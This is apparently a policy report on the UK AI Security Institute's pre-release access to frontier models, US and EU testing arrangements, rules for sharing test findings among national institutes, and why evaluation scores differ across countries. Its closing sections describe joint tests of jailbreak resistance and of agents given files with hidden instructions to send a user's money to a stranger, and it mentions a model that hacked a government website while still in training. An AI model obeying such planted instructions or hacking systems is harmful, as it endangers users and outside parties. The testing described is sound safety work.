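By September Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI did not receive it. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received the model. He added that UK AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

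On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Business Standard carries the Bloomberg story as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

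No one involved confirmed the request on the record. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic refused to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. The White House answered neither outlet. The British government said in a statement that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies, but did not mention the request. Three sources on both sides of the Atlantic make it likely that the request was real, but they do not prove that it was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico said only that the company appeared to have complied.

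It is also unclear how new the policy was. The US official told Politico that it had applied to "every new frontier model that comes out", whereas Bloomberg called it a change. Both could be right if US agencies had always started testing first and the change in September was that British testers had to wait for them to finish.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If that link is correct, UK AISI lost less than it did with Mythos 5.1, because it could test the released versions as any customer could, but it still lost the chance to find a fault before the public had the model.

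The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US would again let UK AISI get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Reuters asked Trump's representatives and two of the companies for comment but had no immediate reply (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

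The following day, Narayan publicly confirmed that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", as The Indian Express reports. This is the strongest official evidence that access had resumed, but Gemini is made by Google, and the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models. Asked about access in general, he said he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that UK AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

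The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. It was probably longer for Anthropic's strongest model, since UK AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

Little has become public since. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri described access as restored but warned that UK AISI could no longer take it for granted. On 1 December 10 Downing Street announced that Andy Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants the G20 countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. So in December Britain was still relying on requests. Neither Narayan's remarks nor the Downing Street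 announcement discloses the terms on which access resumed or whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Who should test first

The American case for going first rests on the models' ability to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks with little human help, which a briefing by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes. A government that gets such a model early can use it to find and close holes in its own networks before anyone else finds them. The administration official gave Politico this reason. The June order also aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). Every additional tester, even a friendly one such as Britain, is another place from which a model's secrets could leak.

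The worry about theft is justified, but it supports the American position less than it seems to. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies do not have the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a thief would do better to attack the developer than a few vetted British testers who use the model remotely and never hold its weights.

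The British government answers that these risks "do not stop at national borders". British and American hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a flaw that US agencies repair only on American systems remains in British ones. The advice that British companies received about Mythos in June also depended on UK AISI having seen the model. The United States benefits too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, and any repairs protect American users.

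Waiting reduces the number of tests that can be run before a model's release. If a hypothetical model is three weeks from release, testers who can run ten attempts each working day have time for 150. If they must wait two weeks for an American review, they have time for 50. Ten successes in 50 attempts would put the true success rate somewhere between 10 and 34 per cent, which is a wider range than 100 attempts would give but still tolerable. The bigger problem is that the last result arrives on the day of the launch, when the company has no time left to change anything.

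The American argument therefore seems a better reason to keep findings secret for a while than to make an ally wait. Both governments could test at the same time, and the British could agree not to disclose any software flaw until the Americans had repaired it. This would protect US networks and keep the whole three weeks for testing. It would not satisfy an administration that wants to go first simply because the companies are American, which was the other reason the official gave.

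Law firms have described the June order differently, and the difference affects when an ally could test a model. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that developers would give the US government access 30 days before public release, so an ally could test during the same 30 days. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the government would get the model up to 30 days before other partners, so an ally would get it later. The September request fits McDermott's description better.

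The order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so a company could lawfully have ignored the September request, but doing so would have been risky. RUSI points out that the export-control order in June showed that the US government can compel what companies otherwise offer voluntarily. Anthropic's newest models had already gone offline once that summer.

### The European Union's legal power

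The European Union can legally compel developers to give it access to their models. Since August 2026, its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against their developers. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not show whether the developer is complying or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can require access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

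| | United Kingdom | United States, under the June order | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with developers | Voluntary framework | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
| Which models | Those the developer offers | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| When | Before release, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release, or before other partners | Mainly after release |
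| If the developer refuses | No test | No penalty in the order | A fine |
| Who tests | An institute that is not a regulator | Security agencies and other departments | A regulator, or experts it appoints |

RUSI prefers the European approach to the American one because the conditions under which the AI Office may ask for a model are public, while the American threshold is secret. But RUSI also reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A developer that shows UK AISI a weakness gets help fixing it, whereas showing the AI Office the same weakness may give the regulator evidence against the developer. Developers therefore have an incentive to give the AI Office only what the law requires.

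The law also does little about models that developers keep out of Europe. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, so the AI Office would have struggled to claim a right to examine it. If the US government forbade a company to give foreigners access while the EU demanded it, the company would probably obey its own government and withdraw the model from Europe. The power is most useful when Europeans already use a model and its developer wants to keep selling it to them.

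Some British politicians want UK AISI to have legal powers too. The peer who raised the Fable 5 guardrails in June asked for a power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. The minister replied that the regulators for each industry were best placed to handle the risks. A power to demand access would be a smaller step than a power to stop a launch, and UK AISI could still use it if a company changed its mind about cooperating. But companies would also see UK AISI as more like the AI Office. A government that wants companies to be candid with testers, and also wants to be able to compel them, could give the legal powers to a separate body so that the testers never have to issue fines.

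### What a government can do without early access

Most governments will never see a frontier model before its release, but they can test it afterwards. They can then learn what their own citizens and attackers can do with the product, which earlier tests cannot fully show. RUSI notes that developers acknowledge the limits of their evaluations, many of which use harmless stand-ins for real attacks. A released model can do a lot of damage. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model with custom scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

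If testers use an ordinary account, the safeguards stay on, and the company may close the account if it notices a stream of dangerous requests. OpenAI, for example, monitors requests and bans accounts that are flagged too often. An institute should therefore tell the developer what it is doing, even when it needs no special access. A new team does not have to build its own tools, because Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, is free and open source. Several other national institutes use it.

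Open-weight models avoid these problems. A government can download one, run it on its own computers, remove the safeguards and repeat a test as often as it likes without asking anyone, and nobody can withdraw the copy afterwards. Open models lag behind the best closed models, which according to RUSI still lead in the hardest work of exploiting software flaws. But test results for open models matter in their own right where public services run on them. Singapore, for example, is building its national AI programme on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

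For unreleased models, a government can ask a partner that has access for a summary. A summary takes little work to obtain and may arrive before the launch, but the recipient cannot repeat the test and has to trust the partner's choice of what to include. The recipient is also limited by the partner's own access. In September 2026, a country that relied on Britain for warnings could have learned nothing about Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's own testing, and might not have known that anything was missing. A partner that sends summaries should therefore say which important models it has not been able to test.

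The remaining option is to pay for independent testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to British firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, and suggest that the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet UK AISI's requirements. But independent testers need access too. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and a firm that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. Before relying on a report, a government should ask who paid for it, which version the firm tested, and whether the developer could change the text.

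A government that buys AI for its own departments has more leverage than one that only wants to study it. The contract can require the supplier to let the government's chosen testers examine the version of the model that officials will use, and to give notice before changing it.

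## Deciding what may be passed on, and to whom

After testing a model, an institute holds the model's score, its own questions and methods, a record of everything the model did, and facts that the developer disclosed in confidence. The institute could publish some of this the same day, but some of it would help a criminal or a competitor. If the institute treats all of it alike, it will either tell its partners too little or lose the developer's cooperation.

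### What a test produces

| Information | What sharing gains | What sharing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result: how often the model succeeded | A quick warning that non-specialists can use | Readers drop the uncertainty; before release, the result reveals that the model exists |
| Method: the tools, settings and prompts | Partners can check the result and test other models the same way | Attackers learn how to bring out a dangerous skill |
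| Test questions | Partners can repeat the test exactly | Developers may train on them; some draw on restricted knowledge |
| Transcripts: the full record of each run | Partners see how the model succeeded or why it failed | They may contain working attack steps |
| Safeguard weaknesses | The developer can repair them, and other developers can look for the same fault | Attackers can use them until the repair |
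| Trade secrets: how the developer built the model | Testers understand the result better and can guess what the next model will do | Competitors benefit, and the developer stops cooperating |
| Release dates | Hospitals and banks have time to prepare | Competitors and investors can act on them; the dates may change |

Test transcripts are often more useful to another tester than the score. A model that breaks into a simulated network in two of ten attempts may have found a real flaw, or it may have found a password that the testers left in a file by mistake. Another tester can tell which only by reading the transcript. But the transcript may also contain a usable attack, so an institute might let a partner's staff read it at the institute instead of sending them a copy.

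If test questions leak, the institute has to write new ones and can no longer compare results with those of earlier models. It can reduce this risk by giving partners only a sample of the questions.

Other information becomes less sensitive with time. A release date stops being secret on launch day, and a safeguard weakness matters much less once it is fixed. It therefore makes sense for the institute to set an end date when it imposes each restriction, because officials rarely go back to old documents to lift restrictions.

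### Share, withhold or judge case by case

At their first meeting, the members of the International Network promised to share research findings and the results of domestic tests "as appropriate". Lara Thurnherr (2025) tries to work out what is appropriate to share in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She wrote for the British and American institutes, which had the best access to developers and therefore the most information to share.

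She starts by asking whether sharing a piece of information would help other institutes do their work, build trust or bring governments closer to agreement. If it would, she asks whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the Network by default. If either is yes, the institute should keep it from the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute should judge the case on its merits.

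Under these rules, an institute would freely share its testing software, its standards for evaluation and risk management, its definition of an AI incident, and what it has learned about running an institute. It would decide case by case on unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and test results for models already on the market. It would withhold model weights and other proprietary information, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and the results of any tests done before a model's release.

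Thurnherr argues that common standards spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. She worries most that an institute that shares too much will lose developers' goodwill. She also points out that a leaked result could direct a rival or an attacker towards something they had not thought worth trying. If all the institutes adopt the same methods, they may all miss the same problem, so some duplicated work is useful.

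Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) drew on an early version of her work in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They suggest that methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They also recommend a formal, secure channel for technical details, like the one national financial intelligence units use.

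Thurnherr's rules are easy to apply, but they leave out the size of the benefit. A yes to either risk question keeps information out of the Network, so a warning that could protect hospitals in ten countries is excluded just as model weights are. The categories are also broad. "Pre-deployment evaluation results" covers both a one-line score and a thousand pages of transcripts, and a government could often share the score safely. Thurnherr accepts that later work should divide the categories more finely.

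### How the proposal has held up

The institutes share most of what Thurnherr thought they should share by default. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI's Inspect software has users even in the United States, and the Network's February 2026 document covers methods. According to ARY News, the British government promised in April 2026 to use the Network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models.

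The rule against sharing results before release has matched practice less well. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos in April 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public. Thurnherr's rules would have barred UK AISI from sharing those findings even with the Network. Anthropic presumably agreed to publication, and the developer's consent seems to have mattered more than whether the model had been released.

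Release is also a less useful dividing line now that companies use their strongest models in-house for months. The OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website was still in training. If an institute had held test results on that model, Thurnherr's default would have kept them from the Network, which includes Australia, even after the hack. Her exception for trusted allies would have allowed the institute to message the Australian government privately. Mythos 5.1 is also hard to classify as released or unreleased, because only selected American organisations can use it.

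Thurnherr also treated Britain and the United States as being in similar positions, because both had frontier AI companies. By October 2026, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described Britain as having no major developer of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) In its request that September, the White House treated UK AISI as an outsider that should wait. Thurnherr had warned that either institute might lose its privileged access and that her framework would need frequent revision. Britain now has to consider both what it shares with countries such as Australia and Canada and what it receives from the United States.

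### How suppliers keep control

Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may see it. Suppose UK AISI sends a finding to the Canadian institute, which wants to tell Japan. The Canadians must first ask UK AISI, which can agree, refuse or offer a shorter version. They may not get round the rule by copying the finding into their own report.

Governments accept this rule because they would share much less without it. But an official may have a warning they are not allowed to use while the person who could give permission is off duty in another time zone. A supplier can avoid some of these delays by listing in the original message everyone who may read it and naming someone who can answer requests at any hour.

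A finding about a frontier model often has more than one originator. The developer supplies the release date and technical documents, the institute produces the score, and an intelligence agency may write some of the test questions. UK AISI, for example, might be free to pass on its score but need the developer's permission to mention the release date. If nobody records who supplied each part, the institute will have to ask every originator for permission to share any of it.

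A security marking shows readers how to protect a document. The British levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and the level determines what clearance readers need and which computers they may use. Further markings can limit the document to certain nationalities or named groups. Even people with the right clearance may read a document only if they need it for their work. The levels differ between countries (the United States still has a Confidential level, which Britain abolished in 2014), so partners need to agree which levels correspond.

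For unclassified warnings, many cyber security teams use the simpler Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is for the individual recipients only. Recipients may share amber information within their own organisation and with clients who need it, and green information within their wider professional community. Anyone may see information marked "clear". An institute could use these labels for most of its findings and reserve formal classification for the few that need it.

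Developer confidentiality is a separate restriction. It rests on a promise to a company, so even an official with the highest clearance has no automatic right to see what the company disclosed. The promise can cover even the name of a model. Michelle Donelan, science secretary until July 2024, said Britain would share information about its tests and their results with Canada, but she would not say publicly which models UK AISI was testing, because this was commercially sensitive (The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies not rivals on AI*).

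The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) requires each government to treat what it receives from the other as confidential, as far as its own laws allow. If the recipient wants to disclose something, it "will seek to provide reasonable notice" to the supplier and will tell whoever receives the material that it is confidential. This is weaker than originator control because the supplier can object to the disclosure but cannot veto it. The memorandum does not authorise the two governments to exchange classified information.

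Under the memorandum, information is not confidential if it is already public, if the recipient already had it or obtained it elsewhere without restrictions, or if the supplier has agreed in writing to release it. The same applies to information the recipient worked out independently, if it has evidence that it did so. If Canada tested a released model and got the same result that Australia had sent in confidence, Canada could publish its own result, but it would need dated records to show that it had not relied on Australia's.

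### Writing a releasable summary

An institute could write a releasable summary, a version of a restricted finding that a wider group is allowed to read.

1. The testers write the full report and note beside each paragraph who supplied the information and how sensitive it is.
2. The author of the summary decides who will read it and what they could do about the finding.
3. The author writes a new text for those readers and leaves out whatever they do not need. Blacking out lines in the full report is quicker, but the gaps show readers where the secrets are.
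4. The author checks what the remaining facts reveal together, since a company's nationality and a launch date may be enough to identify the model.
5. Someone who ran the tests confirms that the shorter version is still accurate.
6. Each originator approves the text, or objects by a deadline that everyone agreed before the tests began.
7. The institute marks the summary with its permitted readers and the date when the restrictions end, and records who received it.

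For the invented model that is three weeks from release, suppose the testers have now made a hundred attempts, of which twenty succeeded. A summary for operators of important computer networks might read:

> A new general-purpose AI model completed 20 of 100 attempts at a long attack on a simulated company network. The true success rate is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the model's success rate against real networks may be lower. We recommend installing outstanding security updates this week. We will send more information by Friday.

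The summary leaves out the company, the release date and the method, but keeps the number of attempts and the test's most important limitation. Readers can act on it without a clearance. The institute should draft the summary alongside the full report, since the approvals may take longer than the writing.

Governments already give the public warnings of this sort. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly urged business leaders and software suppliers to act on the risks from AI (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*). Anyone can follow such advice, but readers must take on trust any part that rests on classified evidence.

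### Britain's agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada

Britain has separate arrangements with each of these countries. The table is based on the official summaries and announcements, which may leave out provisions of the agreements.

| | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, renewed October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they intend to share | Information "across the breadth of their activities" | Information on AI capabilities and risks, testing practice, research findings | Information on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods; lessons on making society more resilient |
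| Stated limits | National laws, regulations and contracts | None | Sensitive reporting goes through "appropriate" channels |
| Channel | Between the institutes | Between the institutes, which also support the Network's work | Regular exchanges; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting |
| Joint work | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Coordinated evaluations, still to be explored |
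| Staff exchange | To be explored | Possible, according to Britain; not in Australia's overview | To be explored |
| Legal force | Not stated; a memorandum of understanding, so probably not binding | Not stated; a memorandum of understanding, so probably not binding | Not stated; a joint announcement of intentions |

None of the published terms obliges an institute to hand over a particular result. The UK-US agreement contains the broadest promise to share, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) makes sharing subject to "contracts". If a developer's agreement with US CAISI forbids it to pass on a result, UK AISI has no claim to that result. US CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This may have changed what US CAISI can tell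 the British without any change to the agreement between the two governments.

The two British descriptions of the agreement also differ. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists sharing access to models and enabling transfers of experts as parts of the agreement. The government's longer note does not mention sharing access, and it describes the institutes as intending only to "explore" staff exchanges. Either way, an institute can share access only if the developer allows it.

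Australia signed its agreement with the UK before its own institute was operating. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the institute as "currently being established", so most information probably came from London at first. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges.

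Australia was also looking for other sources of information. It published its memorandum with Canada that March and signed one with Anthropic in April. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for technical exchanges with the Australian institute, though it has no legal effect. A government with several sources can compare their accounts and turn to the others if one stops sharing information.

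Canada's partnership with Britain is older, and its plans for staff exchanges seem to have shrunk. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries undertook to put measures in place for secondments, and planned to share computing power and work towards a memorandum of understanding. The Cabinet Office announcement of October 2026 promises only to explore staff exchanges and does not mention computing. Secondments had probably not become routine by then.

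Of the three, only the renewed partnership specifies a route for sensitive information in its published terms. That route uses the existing Five Eyes system, so Britain and Canada do not have to build a new one. In 2024, Adan and colleagues recommended a similar approach for national security work. But the announcement does not define "sensitive reporting", and officials also need to decide whether a message goes to Ottawa alone or to all five governments.

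The channel excludes most of the Network, because only Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, of the ten founding members, belong to the Five Eyes. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union do not, so Britain must send them a releasable summary or make a separate arrangement with each. If officials get used to sending everything difficult through the Five Eyes, these partners will receive less than Britain could safely share with them.

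### Whether the UK–US agreement is still in use

The two institutes still work together, but the status of the 2024 agreement is unclear. The best public evidence that they exchange information is NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which describes research and evaluations that US CAISI completed with UK AISI and that led both companies to improve their security. The institutes could hardly have done this work without telling each other about weaknesses in the models. NIST added that they "continue to work" on best practice in measurement and on understanding the most advanced models.

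In October 2026, after the dispute over access, The Indian Express reported that UK AISI was working with the US government and the major developers. Neither report mentions the 2024 agreement, and neither government appears to have announced that it has ended or renewed the agreement. The agreement did not prevent the White House from asking companies to withhold models from UK AISI. A British official who plans to send something sensitive to US CAISI should therefore ask in writing which confidentiality terms now apply.

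### What developers tell one another

AI companies have their own arrangement for sharing information that governments find hard to share. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cyber attacks (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). Competitors have reason to do this because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's.

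The Forum's mandate includes sharing with governments and civil society, but only its member companies signed the agreement, so it does not entitle an institute to receive anything. If an institute such as UK AISI finds a weakness that may affect several developers, it can still ask the company concerned to warn the others through the Forum. The warning then goes straight to people who can fix the weakness, and the institute does not have to describe it to other governments. The institute should ask the company to confirm that it has sent the warning, because the institute has no other way of knowing.

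There is demand for a broader system. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked better sharing of information and incident reports second in importance among AI security measures and sixth in value for money. The group was small, and its rankings do not show whether the companies' existing agreement works.

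### One finding and five readers

In the invented case, the testers recorded 20 successes in 100 attempts and found a weakness in the model's safeguards. The launch is a week away, and the company is working on a fix. It has agreed that the institute may name the model to its own government and one partner institute. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the information.

| Reader | Before release | After release and repair | What the institute keeps back |
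|---|---|---|---|
| Partner institute | The score and its range, the model's name and version, an outline of the test, the fact that a weakness exists | The method and selected transcripts | Trade secrets; questions reserved for future tests |
| Foreign ministry | The releasable summary, a list of governments already told, wording that diplomats may use | The model's name, for use with other governments | The method and transcripts |
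| Science adviser | The score and its range, the release date, the likely effect on hospitals and banks | Whether the repair worked | How to exploit the weakness |
| Research funder | The general problem: nobody knows how well simulated attacks predict real ones | The published paper; data for approved researchers | Working attack steps |
| Public | General advice to install security updates | The score, its range and the limits of the test | Test questions; any method that still works |

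Readers receive the information they can use, largely regardless of seniority. The partner institute gets more technical detail than the science adviser because it can check the result. The adviser gets the release date because the health service may need to put extra security staff on duty that week. The foreign ministry needs to know which governments have already heard, so that an ambassador does not present old news as confidential.

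The right-hand side of the table depends on the company repairing the weakness, and the company might not finish in time or might decide the weakness is tolerable. If the institute has promised to stay silent until the repair, the company can keep the finding secret indefinitely. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often avoid this problem by giving the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. An institute could write a similar deadline into its access agreement. After the deadline, it would tell partners and the public that the weakness existed and how serious it was, but still not how to exploit it.

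## Making test results comparable across countries

When an institute compares a partner's score with its own, the two can differ even if both are correct. For example, the partner may report that a model succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts, while the institute's own testers get 50 per cent. One team may have made a mistake, but the teams may also have given the model different instructions, tools or time, worked in different languages, or counted successes differently.

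### One set of runs, several scores

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each of ten hacking tasks ten times. It solves one task nine times, one task four times, two tasks three times each, one task once and the other five never, for a total of 20 successes in 100 attempts. The table shows some of the scores an institute could report.

| How the institute counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
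| Average over all attempts | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Tasks solved in more than half the attempts | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Average, with a lower computing limit that would have cut off five of the successes | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Average, without two unsolved tasks that turn out to be faulty | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Average, with a grader that also accepts eight half-finished attacks | 28 of 100 | 28% |

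All of these are defensible. Counting the tasks solved at least once (researchers call this "pass@10" when there are ten attempts) suits questions about attackers, who can keep trying and need to succeed only once. The average is a better guide to a product that has to work first time. An institute that counts tasks solved at least once and leaves out the faulty tasks will report 63 per cent, while one that uses the average and the lower computing limit will report 15 per cent. A minister who saw both figures could easily think the institutes had tested different models.

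Other choices change what the model does. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools) can raise a score. A model may also be less capable, or less careful, in Telugu than in English. Testers can set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Some hosting companies run a compressed version of a model that performs worse than the original. A person or another AI model also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and graders disagree.

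### From Seoul to San Diego

The International Network exists largely to deal with these differences. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The British government described this as an agreement to launch the first international network of institutes, in an announcement that Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) cite in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*.

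The United States hosted the launch in San Francisco that November. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting people from fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not members, and neither are China and India, which have their own institutes.

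In December 2025 the members met in San Diego. That month they also dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator for 2026. According to DSIT, Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, promised to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

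UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the official explanation for the new name, which is that the Network has "re-focused its work on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation". The Network had good reason to do so, because the joint exercises had shown that members could not always agree on whether a model's answer was harmful. Until they can, they have little hope of comparing how safe models are in different countries.

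The name can also be read as a retreat from safety. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. The Network now justifies its work mainly by the need for trust and confident adoption of AI, and its 2026 guidance leaves out tests of safeguards. Before the name change, two of its three joint exercises had tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

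The new name may have helped keep the United States involved. The country took no part in the July 2025 exercise but hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, though the order of events is the only evidence for the link. But the Network's published work has become narrower as well as more technical, and a new joint exercise on safeguards would be the clearest sign that its members are still interested in safety.

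### The pilot and the language tests

The table below summarises the Network's three published joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks; two others for hacking |
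| Test | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm; separate cyber tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 in one of the benchmarks | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Others known to have run models | None | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |
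| Main finding | The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Agents behaved safely in fewer than half the tasks; AI graders often disagreed with people |

The three leaders ran the pilot just before the San Francisco meeting, as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). They tested an open model from Meta on benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. The report says other members gave "input" but does not name them.

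The second exercise was much larger. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran all the language tests. An AI grader then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language checked its decisions. The members presented the first results in Paris in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account.

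Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85 per cent of the time on average and the other's 74 per cent. The report does not state which model got which score. No language fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent below English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, though, the better model scored about 8 per cent lower in English than in its best language.

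The AI grader's reliability also varied by language. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 per cent in English. Most commonly, they disagreed when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. If Britain and Japan had each relied on this grader, a difference between their scores could have come from the grader as much as from the model.

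Translation caused subtler problems. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that would fail the test in another country would be acceptable in Canada.

Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run in each language. Singapore had repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, using slightly different computer set-ups. These reruns came closest to the case that matters most in practice, where two governments test the same model separately and compare scores.

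### The agent tests

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools, such as an email program or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group consisted of requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

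An agent passed if it refused the harmful requests, ignored the hidden instructions and completed the harmless tasks safely. The better model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. Seah and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable with those of the previous exercise, which used different models and prompts, but they think agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots. The samples were also small, so a difference of 2 per cent between two languages amounts to about three tasks.

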